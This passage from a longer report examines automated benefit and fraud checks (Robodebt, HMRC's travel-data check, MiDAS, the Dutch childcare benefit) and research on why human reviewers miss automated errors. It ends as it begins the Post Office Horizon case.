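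The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It made 57 recommendations, including that the agency should consult frontline staff when it designs a programme and should write down the assumptions behind any forecast of savings.

### The ruling and the repayments

Amato took the government to court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the exact period in question. The government settled that November, so it never defended averaging at a full trial. As part of the settlement, the Federal Court declared that averaged income data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

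A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them (ZDNet, *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*). The Royal Commission gives the refunds as A$746 million. Nobody knows how many of these people had been overpaid by less than the government claimed, because the department never collected the evidence needed to tell.

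The first class action settlement, in 2021, provided A$112 million in new money, which had to cover interest for some claimants and everyone's legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The settlement is often described as worth A$1.8 billion, but nearly all of that was debt the government had already agreed to refund or cancel.

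The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants appealed against their own settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Attorney-General, Rowland, said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million, including A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can be paid, and that those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

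Recovering overpaid benefits is a legitimate aim, but whether officials pursued it in good faith is disputed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people referred to it and none by the other four.

### HMRC's travel check

HMRC, the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but some don't tell HMRC, which may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. HMRC originally estimated that such claims cost it £10 million to £30 million a year. To find these parents, it asked the Home Office to match its claimants against airline passenger data.

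The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) documents this check from its fairly careful pilot to its careless rollout. For the pilot, between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the data recorded travel plans, so someone who cancelled a holiday could look like an emigrant. Experienced staff therefore searched HMRC's payroll records first and removed anyone who seemed to be still working in Britain. HMRC immediately stopped everyone else's payments and asked them for proof of residence.

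The pilot looked like a success. HMRC judged 61% of the people it contacted ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. It forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The rollout began in August 2025 with three changes:

- HMRC moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end. It had planned to use experienced tax credits staff, but they weren't available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
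- The Home Office searched five years of travel data, when the pilot had covered 12 months. Nobody at HMRC had planned this. The proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before, so HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.
- People who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The pilot's letter had six pages. HMRC wanted more information about rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it did not test the new form.

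Operations staff made the first and third changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed how the changes would affect families. HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden.

By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped payments in all of them. Some of the parents had flown out of Britain and come home by ferry or train, so the flight data didn't show their return. Others lived in Northern Ireland and had flown back to Dublin, then driven across the border. The longer search period also caught parents whose child was born after the trip.

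| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the employment check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The share of matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. But the pilot wasn't very precise either, since 46% of its matches turned out to be eligible or dropped out at the employment check, compared with 59% in the rollout.

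Those percentages understate how much worse the rollout was for families. In the pilot, HMRC wrongly stopped payments to 1,411 people, excluding the 527 with British jobs, who never lost a payment. In the rollout, it stopped payments to 14,156 people whom it later confirmed as eligible or removed, ten times as many. There were about 6.5 times as many suspensions, and the share that were wrong was about 1.5 times as high.

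Keeping the employment check at the start would have spared only the 5,327 people whom it eventually cleared. Another 8,829 eligible people would still have lost their payments, nearly half of the remaining cases. Stopping payments before asking any questions did more damage than any of the three changes, and HMRC had also done this in the pilot.

The fall from 54% to 38% is open to some doubt. HMRC attributes it to a decision, after complaints began, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. That probably did let some ineligible claimants through. The pilot's figure may also be too high, because HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible parents who never opened the letter.

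Press figures can differ from these because HMRC's published percentages are mostly based on enquiries opened, while the National Audit Office's are based on matches investigated. The pilot's 2,245 ineligible claims were 61% of its 3,656 enquiries but 54% of its 4,183 matches. In the rollout, HMRC opened an enquiry for every match it investigated, so the ineligible share is 38% on either basis. Comparing that with the pilot's 61% instead of 54% exaggerates the fall. Figures also depend on their date, because HMRC closed eligible cases sooner. By the end of December 2025 it had closed 93% of them but only 10% of the ineligible ones, so counting only closed cases would have put the share of eligible families at about 94%.

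### How HMRC corrected it

For the first seven weeks HMRC opened only a few hundred enquiries a week. It then sped up quickly, and calls from worried parents began to climb in early October. HMRC recognised the problem around the middle of the month, but it opened nearly 10,000 enquiries, about 40% of the total, in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October. When a check grows this fast, its last two weeks can do almost as much harm as all the weeks before. Parents had a month to answer, so HMRC sent thousands of letters before it could have learned much from the replies to the first large batch.

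At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It ran a simpler employment check on all the open cases and had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and offered compensation to those who could show loss or distress. Most eligible families had an answer within weeks, though roughly 1,000 were still waiting at the new year. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. The total may be low mainly because few people claimed, rather than because there was little harm.

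HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It attributes the saving to about 9,500 ineligible claims, or about £6,300 each. Child benefit for one child is about £1,400 a year, so the estimate evidently includes several years of payments for each claim. HMRC has not yet worked out the cost of putting things right.

HMRC restarted the check in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, about 1% of the October peak, and raised it to 100 in the second half of April. Payments now continue for at least a month while the claimant replies. HMRC again checks employment at the start of the process, and the travel data include ferries and trains.

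HMRC told auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend a payment. But the travel match influenced those decisions, so it counts as part of an automated decision system in the sense used here. The auditors blame weak oversight and do not question HMRC's good faith. HMRC also responded quickly, as one would expect of an agency willing to be corrected.

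### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, with the declared aims of replacing an ageing computer system, working more efficiently and catching fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS relied on mismatched records, but it used them to find people guilty of fraud, not just to claim that they owed money.

A federal appeals court described the process in 2019, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a case that former claimants had brought against officials and contractors. At that stage the court had to take the claimants' account as true. On that account, it worked like this:

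1. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what employers had reported, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. MiDAS therefore spread the wages evenly over the quarter, as Robodebt did over longer periods.
3. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which did not explain the reason for the suspicion. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information.
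4. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud.

The questionnaire often went to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. Failing to reply then counted as evidence of intent to defraud, although fraud requires that the person knowingly lied.

Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims $300 a week for the remaining seven. Spread over all 13 weeks, his wages come to $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden $500 in each week he claimed. The agency demands the $2,100 back and adds a fraud penalty of four times that amount. He owes $10,500 before interest, and the agency can take it from his wages and tax refunds.

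The agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without any human involvement between October 2013 and August 2015, and reversed 20,965 of them. This review is the source of the best-known statistic about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time. The figure applies only to those fully automated fraud findings. It does not cover findings in which an employee took part, or the large amount of routine processing that MiDAS also did.

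A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 fraud findings from the same period. The agency found that about 70% were wrong, with error rates of 85% for the 40,195 automated findings and 44% for the 22,589 in which a person had played some role. Even 44% is indefensible for accusations of fraud. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, so these figures do not show how many owed nothing.

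The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the money it had seized. Good faith is in dispute here too. Former claimants argued that the people in charge knew of the faults and kept the system running, and the agency stood to collect large sums in penalties. But managers may well have taken the large number of fraud findings as a sign that the new system was working.

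### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch childcare benefit was meant to help parents work by paying part of the cost of nurseries and childminders. The tax authority paid the money in advance and checked afterwards whether the family was entitled to it. From about 2005 to 2019 it wrongly demanded repayment from tens of thousands of parents, often of sums that ruined them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

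Two Dutch parliamentary inquiries, which reported in December 2020 and February 2024, give a broader account than the story about a racist algorithm often told outside the Netherlands. Three things caused the harm, each accounting for a different part of it.

Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of it, the tax authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. For example, if a year of childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered 90%, the parents received €9,000 and had to pay €1,000. If they could prove that they had paid only €700, the tax authority reclaimed the full €9,000. Under a proportionate rule, it would have counted €9,700 of costs, allowed a benefit of €8,730 and reclaimed €270.

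The tax authority argued that the law left it no choice, and for years the country's highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the authority could take account of what parents had actually paid. The law had not changed, which suggests that it had never strictly required the harsher reading. The 2020 inquiry blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

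From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical risk model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Citizenship is a poor proxy for fraud, and using it made parents without Dutch citizenship more likely to face a check that could go disastrously wrong.

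Officials' suspicion of fraud shaped how they carried out the checks. In 2013 the press revealed that criminal gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to collect benefits they weren't entitled to. Politicians demanded action, and the tax authority set up a team to pursue childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud. The team treated an agency's customers as a group. In 2014, for example, it stopped the benefits of about 300 parents because they used the same childminding agency, before it had evidence against them individually. Officials assumed that 80% of the parents in such a group were probably cheating. They asked for documents, rejected what the parents sent and often didn't say what was missing.

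The harm can't be divided exactly among suspicion, the repayment rule and the model, because their effects multiply. In the earlier formula, suspicion raised the error rate and the repayment rule raised the harm per wrong decision. The model affected how the errors fell across the population. Officials had chosen the 300 parents through their childminding agency, so those parents would have lost their benefits even without the model. Under a proportionate rule, a family that had lost a receipt would have owed a few hundred euros. The repayment rule therefore probably did the most to ruin people, and it had the least to do with computers. This doesn't excuse the model, which discriminated whether or not it caused most of the debts.

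Helping parents and preventing fraud were both legitimate aims. Whether officials acted in good faith is harder to judge. Many believed they were applying a strict law as the courts had told them to, but others went on treating parents as fraudsters without evidence. The 2020 inquiry described a collective failure in its report, "Unprecedented Injustice". The 2024 inquiry looked at Dutch fraud policy more widely and warned that the same thing could happen again.

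### The four checks compared

| Check | What the agency saw | What it concluded | What happened if the claimant couldn't answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Yearly earnings that didn't match fortnightly reports | A debt | Repayment, often with a 10% penalty |
| HMRC | A flight out and no flight back | A move abroad | Payments ended |
| MiDAS | Quarterly wages that didn't match weekly claims | Fraud | Repayment, plus a penalty of four times the sum |
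| Dutch childcare benefit | Missing proof of payment, or a suspect childcare agency | No right to any of the benefit | Repayment of the whole year |

In all four places, the warning signs were worth investigating, and some claimants really had under-reported their earnings or moved to Spain. The agencies went wrong by acting on those signs before anyone had investigated them, and by counting silence against people who might have moved house, thrown away their pay slips or failed to understand a 14-page letter. Reversing the burden of proof also hides mistakes, because an innocent person who gives up and pays looks the same in the agency's records as a guilty one.

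The four cases were less alike in their use of automation. MiDAS could go from a mismatch to a finding of fraud with no human involvement, while Dutch officials read files by hand and still ruined people. HMRC's staff stopped every payment themselves. Removing people from the process made Robodebt and MiDAS cheap enough to run on a huge scale, but the Dutch case is strong evidence that putting officials back is not enough if the rules and their superiors require them to distrust claimants.

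They also differed in how long the error lasted and how much of the harm could be undone. HMRC stopped after about three months, and for most families the damage was a late payment, which can still be serious for a parent with no savings. MiDAS made automated fraud findings for nearly two years, and Robodebt ran for more than four. For well over a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay whole years of benefit, and by the end some of them had lost their homes.

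HMRC's mistake was probably the easiest of the four to avoid, because HMRC already held the payroll records that cleared 5,327 of its claimants. To avoid theirs, Robodebt's officers would have had to write to employers, and the Dutch tax authority would have had to give up a reading of the law that the courts supported.

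## Why do human reviewers miss the system's errors?

Michigan's fraud findings were wrong 44% of the time even when employees played some role in them. Some of those employees may have had no way to check MiDAS's conclusions. Others may have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or overlook what it omits, despite evidence that it is wrong.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a commission error as acting on a wrong output, and an omission error as missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the payday program reports that a claimant earned too much in March. An officer makes a commission error by stopping the benefit even though a pay slip on file shows two four-weekly payments that month. An officer makes an omission error by approving a claim with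 an obviously forged pay slip because the program did not flag it.

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People with the computer missed events that it failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. Some also followed its wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

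### Why deferring can seem sensible

Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions by a system that gets 95% of them right. Working alone, the officer would get 80% right, and the officer's mistakes are independent of the system's.

- The system is wrong in 50 cases, and the officer would judge 40 of them correctly.
- The system is right in 950 cases, and the officer would misjudge 190 of them.

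The officer and the system disagree in 230 cases, and the system is right in 190 of them, or 83%. An officer who always deferred to the system would make 50 mistakes instead of 200. Deferring is reasonable here, but it means the officer catches none of the system's errors and the review achieves nothing.

If the officer also sees the claimants' pay slips, and this raises the officer's accuracy to 99%, the officer and the system disagree in about 59 cases. The officer is right in 84% of them. An officer who still defers to the system is ignoring good evidence, which is called automation bias.

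Officers with good evidence may not look at it, because their attention is limited. If the system is wrong in one case in 50 and a full check takes ten minutes, an officer needs more than eight hours, on average, to find one error. After weeks of checking mostly correct outputs, most people would start to skim. A heavy workload makes this worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice.

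Disagreeing with the system also takes more work than agreeing and can carry more risk. An officer can often accept a recommendation with one click but must write down reasons for rejecting it, or persuade a manager. If the rejected recommendation later proves right, the officer is easy to blame. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that a doctor may be liable for disregarding a correct recommendation, but also for following a wrong one.

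### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

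| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. But the drop in accuracy may be different in ordinary practice. Sánchez points out that real systems are wrong far less often than the 12 times in 40 used in the study, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences. The drop is also measured against their accuracy with correct suggestions, which may have been higher than their accuracy without any.

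*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 after seeing the false finding. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than it protected Dratsch's, but 30 readings per group is too few to be sure.

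Both studies measured commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service each read 60 examinations with and without AI. Among cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader detected 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors, so this result is also uncertain. If it holds up, a missing prompt can do as much damage as a wrong one, and it gives the reader no claim to question.

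Reviewers may miss a system's errors even when it explains its output. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 clinicians used written cases and X-rays to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. Advice from a systematically biased AI model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the model's prediction. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that these explanations did not significantly protect them from the wrong advice.

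This kind of explanation is an approximation that software computes after the prediction. Sánchez warns that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, and that a persuasive one may raise a doctor's trust without making errors easier to spot. If an explanation highlights part of the lung, the doctor still can't tell from it whether the model has interpreted that part correctly.

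Language models write fluently, which might make their mistakes even more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases. Graders who didn't know which advice a doctor had received scored the doctor's reasoning.

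Doctors with error-free advice from ChatGPT averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's cases had wrong advice, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the affected cases was about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, though they didn't have to.

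The training evidently didn't make these doctors immune. It may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

### Is it the machine or the advice?

The 2025 trial may show the effect of wrong information from any source, since doctors might have done just as badly after reading the same errors in a colleague's note. Testing this would require a third group that received the same flawed text but believed a human specialist had written it. If that group also scored about 73%, the trial would be evidence that doctors trust advice too readily in general, rather than machines in particular.

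A fourth group with no advice would show how much of the 11.6-point gap came from wrong advice and how much from the loss of good advice. The gap combines the two because the control group had correct advice on all six cases. If doctors working alone had scored 78%, for example, the wrong advice would have lowered scores by about 5 points, and the rest of the gap would come from the good advice that the second group didn't get.

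Reviewers may defer to any advice that sounds expert, whether it comes from a computer or a person. Sánchez cites an experiment that gives this some support. Researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert, and doctors' accuracy suffered to a similar extent. If reviewers do defer to anyone who sounds expert, training them to distrust computers would be little use. But a mistaken system can still do more harm than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same advice in every hospital that uses it, while the colleague misleads only the people who ask them.

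Records from 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics give some idea of what happens outside experiments. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful language-model recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and that 67 of them, more than half, appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians might have made the same decision without the model. The model also helped remove an existing risk in 118 visits. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days.

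### Warnings and confidence colours

In a 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Pakistani group (Qazi, Ali and colleagues) describes a trial of a way to make doctors more careful. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw two warnings: a statement of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and a traffic light for the particular case.

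The traffic light came from three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each rated its confidence in the advice. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial under the same title, explains the colours:

- Red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. Even then, a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

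Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or quite large. The published summary gives one score for all six cases, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from rejecting the wrong advice. Either warning might have produced most of the gain, because the doctors saw both together.

The traffic light might work less well with real errors than with planted ones. It works only if other models detect the error, and Kim and colleagues found that different language models often make the same mistakes. The trial's light relied partly on GPT-5.1 to rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1. If all three models made the same mistake, the doctor could see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

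Simple written warnings are cheaper, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments. Participants classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether dark or light cells were more common, which people can do well without help. A simulated AI that repeatedly made the same kind of error assisted them with 60 images, and then they classified 25 more alone.

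In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that the AI was 20% wrong and others that it was 80% correct. These statements mean the same thing, but students who read about the errors were less likely to follow wrong suggestions and less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they later worked alone. Repeating the mistake is worrying because a reviewer who has absorbed a system's bias is no longer much of a check on it, and may keep making the same errors after the system is switched off.

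In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped. The third experiment added a group without AI, which made fewer errors than the group that had both the AI and the warning. A warning can therefore reduce the harm from bad advice without eliminating it. However, the task was artificial, and the AI was so poor that ignoring it would have been a good strategy.

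### Workers who caught the errors

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County often did notice when the system was wrong. Call workers there use the 1-to-20 risk score described earlier to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. After the county introduced the score in August 2016, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the model, often a zero where a family had a record. Some scores came out too low and others too high, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

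Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reasons, because when they investigated referrals with scores that were too low, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families, compared with 15% for the others in that range.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, which meant a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of all referrals with this label, so they did not always follow it, but they investigated 57% of those that had it by mistake. Some of these families may have been only just below the threshold and worth a visit anyway.

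De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' conditions to test what made the difference, but they suggest some likely reasons. Workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, which often still held the information that the fault had replaced with a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Workers who joined later and had always used the score might be less able to notice when it was wrong.

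Another study of the same county, by Cheng and colleagues (2022), found that workers reduced racial disparities that the tool would have produced on its own. The researchers soon received corrected data and repeated their analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give these shares of children whose referrals led to an investigation:

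| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The gap was nearly the same with the tool as before it, so the workers mainly stopped the tool from widening it. It is unclear whether their decisions were also more accurate than the tool's. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, and in the second it was 2 points less accurate. The researchers now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate.

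A tool can sometimes correct its users' errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

### Following some advice and ignoring the rest

People who override a system don't always override its mistakes. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what a person already believes, such as a stereotype, and disregarding it when it doesn't. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for this. Participants showed no general tendency to defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person they were judging, whether it came from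 an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect in the second experiment may also have been weaker than it looked.

Real decisions by American judges show a similar pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. They also describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. An agency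 that counted only how often its reviewers disagreed with a system could mistake either pattern for careful oversight.

Other reviewers reject good advice because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than people. In the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake, but were more willing to use one if they had some control over its output.

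A trial by Goh and colleagues may be an example. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but Sánchez notes that nobody tested this. They may also have asked the model poor questions.

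Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same hospital. Staff may trust a system whose errors they never see and ignore one that often raises false alarms, as some did with Epic's sepsis alerts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would help with the first system but make them more likely to ignore the second.

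### What reviewers need to catch errors

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of systems in high-impact areas, but Vicente and Matute point out that these laws don't define adequate oversight. The experiments and the Allegheny study suggest that reviewers catch errors when they have independent information, time, authority and feedback. The evidence for these conditions is mostly indirect, since nobody seems to have tested all four together.

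A reviewer with independent information can check the system's output against facts the system didn't use. Allegheny's workers had the phone call and the original records. Robodebt's officers had Deanna Amato's own income reports, but their instructions largely kept them from using those reports. An officer who sees only the averaged figure has little basis for disputing it.

Reviewers also need the skill to interpret that information, and they may lose it if the system does most of the work. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so the fall may have had another cause.

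The time a reviewer needs depends on what they have to check. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that this kind of help works well partly because a radiologist can quickly inspect the area the AI has marked. Checking a written diagnosis, however, can take almost as much thought as making one. An agency that buys a system to save staff time may allow too little time for anyone to review its output properly.

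A reviewer has authority if they can reject the output without being punished. Allegheny made disagreement harder by requiring a supervisor's approval, yet workers still declined to investigate about a third of the referrals labeled mandatory. Requiring approval only for disagreement gives staff a reason to agree when they are unsure. Holding reviewers accountable for both agreeing and disagreeing would be fairer, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that accountability reduces automation bias.

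Without feedback, even a reviewer with the other three can't learn when to trust the system. Allegheny's agency could see whether an investigation led to a case, but it learned less about families it decided not to visit. Sánchez observes that doctors see sepsis alerts one patient at a time, so they have no good way to judge a model's accuracy across a hospital. An officer who approves a debt may learn even less, because the result of any appeal may go to another office months later.

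## Why do errors continue after people report them?

Institutions learn about many of their mistakes from appeals, but appeals reveal only a fraction of them. Suppose the payday program wrongly stops 1,000 people's benefits, 5% of those people appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win. The agency sees

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40 errors

Suppose a program makes 20,000 decisions and 1,000 of them are wrong. If 50 of the people affected appeal and 40 win, a count of successful appeals misses the 950 who never appealed and the 10 who appealed and lost. Counting only successful appeals gives an error rate of 0.2%, while the true rate is 5%.

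The agency can't estimate the total number of errors from these 40, because it doesn't know what share of the wronged people appealed. The 80% success rate doesn't help much either, since people with good records and strong cases are more likely to appeal. The number of reported errors can also fall while the actual number stays the same. If the agency replaces its appeals phone line with a long form and only 2% appeal, it will see 16 errors instead of 40 and may think the program has improved.

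### How a mistake outlasts the complaints

A reversed burden of proof lowers both the share of people who appeal and the share of appeals that succeed. A claimant who needs payroll records from an employer that has closed may not bother to appeal, and may lose if they do. If 3% appeal and half of them win, the agency sees only 15 of every 1,000 errors.

Agencies also tend to handle complaints one by one. If 20 officers share the 40 successful appeals, each sees about two. Each officer restores the payments and closes the files, and nobody notices that all 40 claimants were on four-weekly pay. HMRC avoided this in 2025, when it saw that the surge of calls from parents was connected and, within weeks, stopped opening enquiries.

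Performance measures can make an error look like a success. If 1,000 wrong decisions each withhold $400, the agency records $400,000 in savings, gives back $16,000 after successful appeals, and still counts the other $384,000 as money saved. A manager whose targets cover savings but not wrongful decisions has no figure that would reveal the problem, and fixing it would make the manager's results look worse.

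Quality checks often test only whether the software followed its rules. A reviewer might check a month with two paydays, confirm that the program added up the pay correctly and stopped the benefit as instructed, and approve the decision. The reviewer would find the mistake only by asking whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

### Post Office Horizon

Starting in 1999, the British Post Office replaced paper accounts in its branches with Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as self-employed contractors, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office treated the shortfall as a real loss and usually told the subpostmaster to pay it.

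Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a subpostmistress recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash at Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu looked for similar cases and found 112 from a five-year period. Staff or subpostmasters had corrected nearly all of them at the time, one by one, without anyone tracing the cause.

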